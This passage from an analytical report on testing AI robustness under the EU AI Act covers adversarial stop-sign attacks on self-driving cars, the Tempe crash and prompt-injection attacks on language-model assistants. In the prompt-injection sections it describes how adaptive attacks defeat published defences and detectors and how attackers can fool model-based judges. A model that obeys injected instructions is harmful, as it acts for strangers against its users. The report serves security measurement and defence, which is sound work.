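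Limits on sensor noise have a similar problem. *When and How Severely* (2026) tested a driving model under increasing noise and found that a single limit for all conditions was stricter than necessary in four of six driving scenarios. The average error in the car's path was also a poor summary, because two kinds of noise can produce the same average error while one causes severe errors more often.

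### Stop-sign attacks in a simulated car

Most earlier research on attacks against object recognition measured only the detector. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested the detector together with the rest of the driving system. They printed full-size stop signs with patterns from published attacks, filmed them from 45 to 4 metres away, and measured how often four detectors recognised them at each distance. They then simulated a car and removed the sign from its detections as often as the detectors had missed it at each distance. The car had a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system and ordinary controllers.

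Four of the five combinations of attack and detector had average success rates of 41% to 71% when tested on the detector alone, but the simulated car never ran the stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

The averages did not show the distances at which the attacks worked. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to brake, so an attack has to make the tracker lose the sign before the car gets that close. With one attack, the sign was still recognisable in 90.4% of frames taken from 15 to 20 metres away.

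The highest attack success rate, 71.2%, is only 4.8 percentage points above the 66.4% that an unaltered sign would score by the same calculation. The rate is an average over nine distance ranges, and the detector, YOLO v2, recognised no unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites misdetection above 70% as evidence of how far component and system results can diverge, but much of that divergence comes from using a metric that doesn't account for how often the detector misses unaltered signs.

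Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for the whole car. They optimised each pattern for the critical distances, between first detection of the sign and the last point at which the car could brake, and matched the sign sizes in training to those a moving camera would record. The share of trials in which the car ran the stop sign rose by about 70 percentage points on average. For the attack on YOLO v2, success rose from 71.2% to 87.8% over all distances and from 33.1% to 84.6% at the critical distances. At 25 mph, the car ran the sign in all ten trials. The earlier success rate of zero therefore reflected attacks that were not designed for the car, much as some image classifiers had looked robust when tested with attacks written for other defences.

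The other components also affected the result. In one test at 35 mph, where the tracker dropped a sign after five missed frames, as in the example above, the original attack on YOLO v5 caused violations in 50% of runs with gentle braking and in none with hard braking. The zero result for stop signs also did not hold for people. An older attack, which uses a patterned T-shirt to hide its wearer from the detector, caused collisions in about 47% of runs without any redesign.

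Two features of the experiment probably favoured the car. Each attack had only ten runs at each speed, and zero failures in ten runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 28%. The simulation also removed detections at random within each distance range. If a real attack causes many consecutive misses, the tracker would lose the sign more often than it did in the simulation.

### Stop-sign attacks on commercial cars

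Tests on real cars avoid the simulator's assumptions. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four popular car models and drove them towards altered signs in a rooftop car park. They didn't have access to the manufacturers' software, so they developed the patterns for the signs using two publicly available detectors and hoped the patterns would also work on the cars.

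Each of the 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign had three runs. The attack never worked in 28 of them. In the other two, which both used the same car, it hid a stop sign in every run. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original researchers transferred the three attacks to unfamiliar detectors.

The "system" in these tests was the sign recognition function, and an attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. The 2023 experiment measured success one step later, by whether the car crossed the stop line.

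One possible reason for the low rate is memory. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. With such a memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed at every stage of the approach, while one who wants to create a false sign has to succeed only once. If fⱼ is the attack's success rate in stage j, the rates for the whole approach are

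hiding = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

creating = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ)

If an attack succeeds 50% of the time in each of five stages, hiding works 3.1% of the time overall and creating works 96.9%, while the usual average would be 50% for both. When Wang and colleagues applied the hiding formula to three published hiding attacks on known detectors, the success rates fell from 56.8%, 87.1% and 47.5% to 6.6%, 45.1% and 5.2%.

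Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the car that failed twice had it. The attacks may have transferred badly to unfamiliar software. The formula also multiplies the probabilities for each stage as though the stages were independent. If a sticker works for the entire approach in half of all cases and not at all in the others, it hides the sign 50% of the time, but the formula gives 3.1%.

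The test conditions also limit what the result shows. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, compared with three seconds at 35 mph, so the cars had far longer than usual to recognise each sign. For any one combination, zero successes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to 56%.

Newer work has begun to settle what counts as a successful attack on a moving car. *ReasonBreak* (2026), which attacks driving models that reason before acting, first subtracts the deviation that occurs without an attack. It then counts an attack as successful if the remaining deviation, averaged over a continuous stretch of time, exceeds a threshold. Averaging over the whole drive could hide a brief but dangerous swerve, while using a single time step could count a random wobble as a success. The score still depends on the threshold and the length of the stretch.

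Few studies include the car's other protections. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) simulates emergency braking and a driver who takes over. It varies the driver's reaction time, but the simulated driver follows fixed rules and may not behave as people do in an emergency.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the accident. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the software's successive outputs:

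| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
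| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected her early enough for the car to stop. From 44 mph, stopping within the software's braking limits takes about 41 metres, so the car had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. The sensors first detected her 3.5 seconds before that point. The system would have passed a test that checked only whether it detected an obstacle in time.

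The failure arose from the way path prediction depended on classification. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects. It predicted that some of these would stay still and that others would travel along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

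The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking no longer could, so the software sounded an alarm and started to slow the car gradually. The car hit her at about 39 mph.

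Several of these design choices are defensible separately. Fewer false alarms are a benefit, and a one-second delay does little harm if path prediction gives several seconds' warning. But testing either function alone could easily have missed their combined effect. Uber later made the software keep an object's history and removed the delay. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

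### Backups and Article 15(4)

One of the car's two possible backups was the automatic emergency braking fitted by Volvo, which built the car, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results may be optimistic, since the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

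The other backup was the operator. Inward-facing video showed that she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. If the timing of such glances is unrelated to hazards, an operator who looks down that often will be looking away at the start of about one hazard in three. Before the crash, she looked down for about five seconds and looked up one second before impact. The NTSB named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of operators as contributing factors. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one a few months before the crash.

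Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act accepts redundancy, including backups like these, as a way to achieve robustness. Nolte and colleagues point out that the 2019 ethics guidelines behind the Act suggest falling back on fixed rules or on a person. The Tempe car nominally had a person as its backup. Article 15(4) doesn't specify how a provider should show that a backup works, but the crash suggests a test in which the provider makes one component fail on purpose and measures how often the backup takes over in time.

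A test of a human backup has to last long enough for boredom to set in. The NTSB calls the operator's distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", and she had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. A volunteer in a one-hour trial would probably do better. A more reliable car may even have a less attentive supervisor, in which case multiplying the car's failure rate by the supervisor's would understate the danger.

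The fleet's record gave little warning either. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Across all its test sites, the company had recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. Even 50,000 drives without a death would show with 95% confidence only that the death rate was below about 1 in 17,000 drives. The record also combined the software's performance with that of its operators, who said they routinely encountered jaywalkers. When an operator took over and avoided a possible crash, the crash statistics omitted any fault in the software.

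### Choosing between model tests and system tests

Developers can easily run model tests after every change to the software. They can repeat exactly the same conditions, and when a result gets worse, they know which component to examine. Testing the 30 attack combinations on a real car took 90 runs in a car park, and the researchers couldn't inspect the software to find out why 28 had failed. Showing with 95% confidence that a car fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 approaches would take about 30,000 approaches without a failure, which is feasible in simulation but hardly in a car park.

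*MetAdv* (2025) describes a platform that can test the driving software alone, then with its real hardware, and then in a real vehicle connected to the simulation. Testers can also replace one component's output with perfect data. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) did this by giving two planners the true positions of all objects in closed-loop simulation. One planner succeeded in 89.7% of events and the other in 56.8%, so a better detector would not fix most of the second planner's failures. The simulated traffic followed recorded paths and did not react to the car, which limits how far the figures apply to real roads.

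For a claim about safety, the system test must take priority, because a car that runs a stop sign is dangerous however well its detector scored. But a model test can come much closer to the system result if its metric accounts for the rest of the car. In the 2023 experiment, attack success at the critical distances reflected the danger far better than success over all distances. A provider could therefore test the detector often and report the misses within those distances and the length of each run of misses. It could then run fewer system tests to check that these figures still predict failures. It would have to repeat that check after changing the tracker or the brakes, since a change in braking alone moved the violation rate between 0% and 50%.

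### What the road-vehicle standards require

Article 15 does not apply directly to road vehicles, but the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes new vehicle-approval rules for AI safety components. For now, engineers rely mainly on the industry's own standards.

ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise even though nothing has broken, such as a perception system that can't classify a person with a bicycle. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the standard's requirements run from specification and design to monitoring vehicles in service. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) explains the standard's two main terms: the acceptance criterion, which represents the absence of an unreasonable level of risk, and the validation target, a value that a developer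 uses to argue that the car meets this criterion.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes how developers then divide the overall criterion among types of situation, with separate targets for simulation, test tracks and roads. Suppose a car may run at most 1 stop sign in 100,000, 2% of its approaches to stop signs are in snow, and the developer allots half of the permitted failures to snow. The target for snow is then at most 1 failure in 4,000 approaches, and showing with 95% confidence that the car meets it takes about 12,000 snowy approaches without a failure. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* adds that earlier work on such targets had not examined whether a car that meets a target in some conditions also meets it in others.

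ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for AI in road vehicles. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) reports that ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to generate artificial edge cases to find gaps in the data and the model. The specification sets out what developers must achieve but not how to verify and quantify it.

The gap is widest for components. ISO 21448 refers to "performance targets" for parts of a system without defining the term, and a developer can't derive a detector's target from the validation target alone. In the example with five missed frames, a car whose detector finds objects in 90% of frames could fail once in 2,000 approaches or once in ten. A usable target would also have to limit how long the detector's misses last, and that limit depends on the tracker and the brakes.

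## A language-model assistant and the measurement of security

A single error by an office assistant built on a language model may be enough for an attack to succeed, whereas tape on a stop sign has to mislead a car's detector for long enough to delay the brakes. Such an assistant might read a user's e-mail and web pages and act through tools, for example by sending messages, moving files or paying invoices. If the text it reads includes an instruction from a stranger, the model may obey it as though it came from the user. This is called prompt injection. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the users themselves try to make the model do something its developer has ruled out.

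Such an assistant isn't automatically high-risk under the EU AI Act. One that helps an employer rank job applicants probably would be, and Article 15 would then require it to resist these attacks.

### What the tester counts

The tester gives the assistant ordinary tasks, with and without hostile instructions in the material it has to read, and calculates four quantities.

| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
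| Tasks completed without attack | Share of ordinary tasks that the assistant completes |
| Tasks completed under attack | Share that it completes without also doing what the attacker wants |
| Attack success rate per attempt | Share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal |
| Success within k attempts | Share of scenarios in which at least one of k attempts succeeds |

The first two are necessary because an assistant that refuses to open any e-mail has an attack success rate of zero. Suppose an assistant completes 180 of 200 tasks when nobody attacks it. Under attack, it completes 150, obeys the attacker in 4, and stops or makes a mistake in the other 46. The attack success rate is only 2%, but the share of completed tasks has fallen from 90% to 75%. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the office could therefore succeed despite the low attack success rate.

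### From one attempt to a hundred

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 1%, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, over 100 attempts.

Attempts are rarely independent, partly because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. An average success rate of 1% could mean that each attempt has a 1% chance in every scenario, which gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. It could also mean that the attack always works in one scenario out of a hundred and never in the rest, in which case the chance of success within 100 attempts is still 1%. For an attacker who doesn't learn, the chance lies between 1% and 63%. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than 63%.

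Published results show how much repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on this 2025 Anthropic model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% within ten and 99% within 100.

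The gap is wider for a newer model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's July 2026 system card, its published account of the model's testing and safeguards, describes 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. The attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario, and 0.54% of the 2,800 attempts succeeded. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, about nine scenarios would have had at least one success, but only one did. About 7.5% of attempts succeeded in that scenario and none in the other 13, which the average doesn't show. A developer would want to know why that scenario was different.

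### AgentDojo and fixed attacks

An early test of such assistants, *AgentDojo* (2024), contains 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how it works. The assistant operates in simulated versions of an office workspace, a bank, a travel-booking service and the messaging program Slack, and the hostile text appears where outside text normally would, such as in the body of an e-mail. After each run, a program checks what has changed, such as whether money has moved, so the test doesn't need a language model to judge the result.

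AgentDojo also gives the assistant the attacker's task as an ordinary user request. If the assistant fails even then, it may have resisted the attack because it couldn't do the task. Without this check, a more capable model could look less secure only because it can carry out more of what attackers ask for.

*AgentDojo* describes its attacks as relatively simple and suggests adding more sophisticated ones. A fixed set of attacks like this takes few resources to run and gives every developer the same test, but a defence can pass by blocking only those attacks.

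### Attacks adapted to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Some add or repeat instructions to keep the model on the user's task. Others train the model on known attacks, use a separate detector to screen its inputs or outputs, or run a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

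The attacks all followed the same loop, in which the attacker proposes a text, sees how well it works, revises it and tries again. Software did this in three ways, and more than 500 people did it in an online competition. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the automated method they thought most likely to work and set no tight limit on computing power. They checked the successful attacks by hand.

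Attack success rates exceeded 90% for most of the defences, although the rates originally reported for most of them were near zero. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against two defences that emphasise the user's instructions, but adapted attacks succeeded over 95% of the time against both. For a model trained to resist known attacks, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four detectors let through more than 90% of adapted attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. One defence depended on a hidden check, and attacks on it succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know about the check and 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

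Part of the rise probably comes from the number of attempts, because the tester tries many versions of an adapted attack before recording a success or a failure. A figure of 96% is therefore not the chance that the next hostile e-mail will work. The defences still look weak, though, because a real attacker can also revise a text.

Image-classifier defences had failed in the same way years earlier, but testers of image classifiers can at least start from AutoAttack. Language models have no automated attack of comparable reliability. On a selection of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The human result combines the efforts of several hundred competitors, so a provider who hires two testers for a week gets a much weaker test.

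### Two developers, one benchmark

Two system cards from 2026 use a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, and both report how often attacks succeed within 15 attempts. Anthropic reports 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's rate is about four times as high, but this may not mean that it is four times as easy to attack.

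But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both cards, with a rate of 20.0% in Anthropic's and 27.0% in OpenAI's. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks from early 2026, and OpenAI used 1,810, including some from a later competition. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and other developers' models with whatever safeguards their public versions had. OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. OpenAI also warns that its comparison figures may come from later versions of older models, so the two companies may have tested slightly different versions of Sol.

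Sol was in both tests, which allows a rough comparison between them. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's in one test, and Astra's was just under a third of Sol's in the other. Opus 5 was therefore probably harder to attack than Astra in this kind of test, though the ratios might change with another set of attacks.

The source of the attacks can also favour some models. Gray Swan collected them in competitions against particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result isn't directly comparable because people developed the attacks partly on that model.

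### Attempts, safeguards and settings

Anthropic also reports three tests intended to approximate an attacker who adapts. These are the results for Opus 5 when it used extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts:

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, safeguards off | Successful attempts, safeguards on | Scenarios breached, off | Scenarios breached, on |
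|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser use | 10 | 3.70% | 0% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Comparing the figures within a row shows what the safeguards add. Comparisons between rows are less reliable because the attackers, scenarios and number of attempts all change. The browser test ran inside a product, Claude Cowork, with stronger safeguards than the other two tests. Anthropic notes that Cowork never runs without safeguards, so its "off" figures describe a configuration that no customer uses. Those figures are useful for comparing models, but a deployer needs the "on" figures.

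A single security score would mean very little for any of the Claude models below, because the setting affects their resistance to attack and can even reverse a ranking. In coding, with safeguards off, attacks succeeded slightly less often against Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 (0.45%) than against Opus 5. In the browser, they succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5, eight times the rate for Opus 5. Extended thinking made the older Claude Opus 4.8 more resistant in coding but less resistant in the browser. VentureBeat reports an even sharper contrast between settings for Claude Opus 4.6, which withstood all 200 attempts in a coding test. In a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

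Another weakness of the coding test is that its attacker had practised on earlier models before Anthropic used it against the new ones. Success per attempt fell from 7.03% for Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5, but if the attacker had practised on Opus 4.8, some of that improvement may only mean that the attacks fitted the old model better. The stop-sign attacks that failed on commercial cars had a similar problem.

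Small counts also fluctuate. The attacker breached Mythos 5 in 8 of 40 coding scenarios without safeguards and in 11 with them. The safeguards presumably didn't help the attacker, so a difference of three scenarios can easily be chance.

### Which figures a buyer can compare

A buyer can compare two security figures if both tests used the same attacks, number of attempts, safeguards and method of judging success, but few pairs of published figures meet these conditions.

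OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of queries containing prompt injections in an internal test, so 0.21% succeeded. Single attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on the Gray Swan benchmark. The two rates are almost identical, but they come from different attackers. OpenAI used GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses to train its models, so Astra may be better at resisting GPT-Red than other attackers.

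Punto Informatico's October 2026 article *Gemini 4 Argon* reports Google's finding that the model follows injected instructions in 0.7% of cases. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives 2.3% for the same model, but this figure is for success within 15 attacks and comes from a different tester. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, calls the model's resistance to prompt injection world class, but complains that Google's safety report often gives scores without making clear what they mean, and that Google sometimes chooses comparison models so that Argon wins.

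The 2.3% comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which runs its benchmarks on many developers' models and publishes the results. This is the best basis for a comparison so far. iAfrica reports that the most vulnerable model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, had a rate of 94.3%. The difference between that and Argon's 2.3% is certainly real, but the difference between Argon and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at 2.5%, may well be due to chance. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this makes it harder for outsiders to check how strong the attacks are. The company also isn't fully independent of the industry, since Anthropic uses its attack software and Nvidia helped develop some of its new benchmarks.

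### What a low rate proves

No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in the browser test with safeguards on, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* took this as a sign that the problem might be solved. For 0 breaches in 129 scenarios, Wilson's formula gives an upper limit of about 2.9% on the breach rate. This limit applies only to similar scenarios and to attackers of similar skill with ten attempts each. As with image classifiers, a stronger attacker can only make the result worse. Nasr and colleagues say that the most testers can do is try hard to break a defence and fail.

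Anthropic says its adaptive tests deliberately favor the attacker, since real attackers usually don't know the system and risk detection with every attempt. This is a fair point about an attacker who targets one company, but it is less reassuring for an instruction on a public web page, which Anthropic notes can reach any assistant that processes the page. If 10,000 assistants read the instruction and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying, about 20 will obey on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. The attacker had to write only one text. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* likewise says that a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker is a meaningful risk and that the problem isn't solved.

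Anthropic's strongest safeguards check both the incoming text and the outgoing actions, and according to the card, the two checks fail independently. But like the stop-sign recogniser and its map, they could still fail in the same cases, and an attacker who adapts will look for those cases. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still succeeded when they combined several safeguards. The zero in the browser test is encouraging because the test measured the two checks together.

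### When the judge makes mistakes

Testers also have to decide whether each attack succeeded. AgentDojo and Anthropic's browser test use a program that checks the environment. This works well when the attacker's goal is a definite action, but the program will miss any harm that its programmer didn't foresee. Testers often use another language model to judge whether a text is harmful.

Suppose a tester makes 10,000 attempts to attack an assistant, and 50 succeed. The judge recognises 90% of the successes and wrongly counts 1% of the failures as successes. It therefore reports 45 real successes and about 100 false ones, a success rate of about 1.45% instead of 0.5%. For a second assistant with only 10 real successes in 10,000 attempts, the reported rate would be about 1.1%. Attacks on the first assistant succeed five times as often, but its reported rate is only about a third higher.

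The melanoma detector had the same problem in the general population, where a small false-alarm rate produced false alarms that outnumbered the few real cases. People can review the 145 reported successes in a day or two. Finding the five successes that the judge missed is much harder, because they are among more than 9,800 apparent failures.

Adapted attacks make this worse. Software that revises its text thousands of times to get a high score from a judge may cause the judge to err instead of the assistant, which inflates the success rate. Nasr and colleagues warn that model-based judges can be manipulated in this way.

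### Why the figures go out of date

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. Opus 5 overtook it in July, and in September Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on the external test. By December, Google's Argon and Carbon led the tracker. A buyer who chose an assistant for its ranking in spring would have had to reconsider by summer.

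The tests also change. Anthropic retired an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, and OpenAI dropped two of its own prompt-injection tests for the same reason. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) acknowledges that its latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests. A near-perfect score on an old test may show only that developers have learned to pass it. A new test can again measure differences between models, but its scores aren't directly comparable with those from the old one. If the attack success rate rises from 1% to 5% between two system cards, the cause could be a weaker model or a harder test. Both developers largely solve this problem by also running the old model on the new test.

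Like robust accuracy, an attack success rate can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. For an assistant, this can happen when new attacks appear or when a customer connects it to a new tool. For example, an assistant that could only read the calendar last month may now be able to pay invoices, and the old test didn't include attacks that try to trigger a payment.

### Patching a program and retraining a model

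Suppose a mail server lets any user open any mailbox because its code lacks a permission check. The developer adds the check and repeats the test that revealed the flaw. If the check is correct, it stops every unauthorised user, however they word the request. Patches sometimes fail or introduce new flaws, but the developer can usually identify the faulty line.

A language model has no such line. The developer can train it on the attack that worked and then confirm that the attack now fails. OpenAI does something similar when it tests Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, and it uses GPT-Red to find weaknesses before release. This is worth doing, but it shows only that known attacks no longer work. The defence that went from 2% to 96% in Nasr and colleagues' study had also been trained on known attacks. Retraining can change the model's behaviour elsewhere, so the developer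 has to repeat the whole test, not just the part that failed. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Part of the assistant is still ordinary software, though. If code outside the model blocks every payment that the user hasn't approved, no wording in an e-mail can remove the block, and the developer can test and patch that code in the usual way. PYMNTS mentions a Microsoft system, FIDES, that controls how information flows through an assistant to prevent some attacks by design. Such rules make the assistant somewhat less useful, because it has to stop and ask more often or can't do certain tasks at all. A provider could therefore list the actions that the software blocks whatever the model does, and report attack success rates for the remaining actions.

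## Why the standards for accuracy and robustness are unfinished

Providers have no harmonised standard on accuracy or robustness to follow when showing that a system meets Article 15 of the EU AI Act. An international series covers the robustness of neural networks, and a European draft covers the evaluation of computer vision. Both are useful for designing tests, but neither sets a threshold that a system has to reach.

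| Document | Subject | Latest stage | Acceptance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-1 | Overview of methods for assessing neural networks | Published | None |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Proofs of robustness | Published in 2023 | None; the user chooses what to prove |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Statistical tests of robustness | Draft of December 2025 | The user sets it in advance |
| prEN 18281 | Metrics for computer vision | Draft of March 2026 | None in its scope or contents list |
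| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy of AI systems | Project begun in August 2026 | No draft listed yet |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness of AI systems | Project begun in August 2026 | No draft listed yet |
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in October 2026 | Covers the organisation, not the system's performance |

"EN" stands for a European standard and "prEN" for a draft of one.

### ISO/IEC 24029 on neural networks

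Part 1 of this series is a technical report that surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Statistical methods measure performance on samples of data, formal methods prove properties mathematically, and empirical methods rely on trials and observation. A technical report sets no requirements, so a system can't pass or fail it.

Part 2 covers formal methods, which can prove, for example, that no small change to an image will alter a classifier's answer. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 24029-2*, the original proposal for this part, argues that it is needed because nobody can test every input and good results on some inputs are weak evidence about others. It lists questions for the engineer, such as which property the system needs and which method can prove it, but not how large a change the system should withstand. One provider could prove stability against changes of one brightness level per pixel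 and another against changes of eight, and both would have used formal methods properly.

The draft of Part 3, which ISO (2025) circulated for comment, covers statistical methods and comes closest to a full test method. The provider first has to specify its robustness objectives, its metrics and the changes the system should withstand, and to set and justify thresholds. It then checks each part of the system's domain against that part's threshold. It tests perturbations separately where possible and then in meaningful combinations, so a street camera might be tested in rain, in darkness, and then in rain at night. After release, the provider regularly collects data from use and repeats the tests with the same thresholds, more often for riskier systems. If the network keeps learning, the provider has to test each update on both the old and the new data.

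The draft distinguishes unusual conditions within the intended domain from conditions outside it. For software that recognises German as spoken in Germany, background noise is within the domain and Austrian German is outside it. A change in the mix of users can also change the score. If the software gets 96% of men's sentences right and 90% of women's, it scores 93% when half the speakers are women but 91.2% when four in five are.

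The draft describes five approaches to measurement:

| Approach | What the tester measures | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | Difference between the metric on ordinary and on changed data | Pass if below the threshold |
| Targeted tests | Share of test cases in which the system responds wrongly to a defined change | Pass if below the threshold |
| Statistical reliability | Estimated probability that the network violates a required property | Pass if below the threshold |
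| Separability | Estimated smallest change that alters a decision | Comparing models only |
| Curvature | How curved the set of the network's outputs is | Comparing models only |

For the approaches with a threshold, the user has to set it before the assessment, based on the task, domain, use case, existing knowledge and good practice. This requirement would have improved the kidney-tumour and tuberculosis studies, which set no threshold. But the draft gives no values, and a provider may wait until the design stage to set the threshold. By then it has a first measurement of the system's performance, so it can choose a threshold it already expects to meet.

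The pass rule that limits how far performance may drop can favour the worse system. If recall may drop by at most 9.5 points, the invented tuberculosis detector B discussed earlier would pass and detector A would fail, although A found more patients overall at the new hospitals.

The rule also compares the measured drop with the threshold without allowing for chance. Suppose a detector finds 95 of 100 tumours on ordinary images and 91 of 100 in other patients on a new scanner, and the provider has set a threshold of 5 points. The measured drop is 4 points, so the detector passes. But the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about −3 to 11 points, so the true drop could be twice the threshold.

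Only one short subclause explains how to measure robustness to attack. The tester calculates the share of inputs that the network misclassifies when an attacker can change each input by up to a fixed amount. The subclause suggests methods such as projected gradient descent and the fast gradient sign method, which takes only one step. It doesn't require the tester to combine attacks or adapt them to the defence. A test that follows this subclause could therefore have produced the inflated accuracy reported for k-Winners-Take-All, the image-classifier defence discussed earlier.

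### The European draft on computer vision

The draft standard prEN 18281 covers systems that interpret or produce images and video. It defines about 40 metrics and assigns them to tasks such as detecting objects, outlining them or following them through a video. According to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *Artificial Intelligence*, the draft went to CEN's members in March 2026 for enquiry, the stage at which national bodies comment and vote. Publication is planned for March 2027.

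Such definitions can greatly change a test's result. An object detector draws a box around each object, so the tester needs a rule for when a box is close enough. The usual measure is intersection over union, which is the area shared by the detector's box and the correct box, divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose a detector draws every box a quarter of its width too far to one side. The two boxes then share 0.75 of a box's area and cover 1.25, which gives a value of 0.6. With a matching threshold of 0.5, every object counts as found and recall is 100%, but with a threshold of 0.7, the same boxes all count as misses and recall is 0%.

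The draft mentions 0.5 as the typical threshold for one metric and requires the tester to report the threshold used for another. It also requires every calculation to be fully reproducible. If some classes are much rarer than others, the tester has to use balanced accuracy, weighted metrics or another established remedy. This would catch the program that outputs "no melanoma" for everyone.

None of this determines whether a system is good enough. The draft is meant to include typical ranges of values for each task, but only to help readers interpret a result. According to its scope, the metrics alone can't guarantee stable performance in every context, and the choice of metrics also depends on the consequences of error.

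The draft also depends on other unfinished documents. For the definitions of accuracy, precision, recall and F1, it refers to a new edition of ISO/IEC 4213. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg dated July, still lists that edition as under development, along with the companion drafts on vision tasks and on datasets. prEN 18281 is itself rough in places. For example, one tracking metric combines "X key types of errors", with the number not yet filled in.

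### From the 2023 request to the new projects

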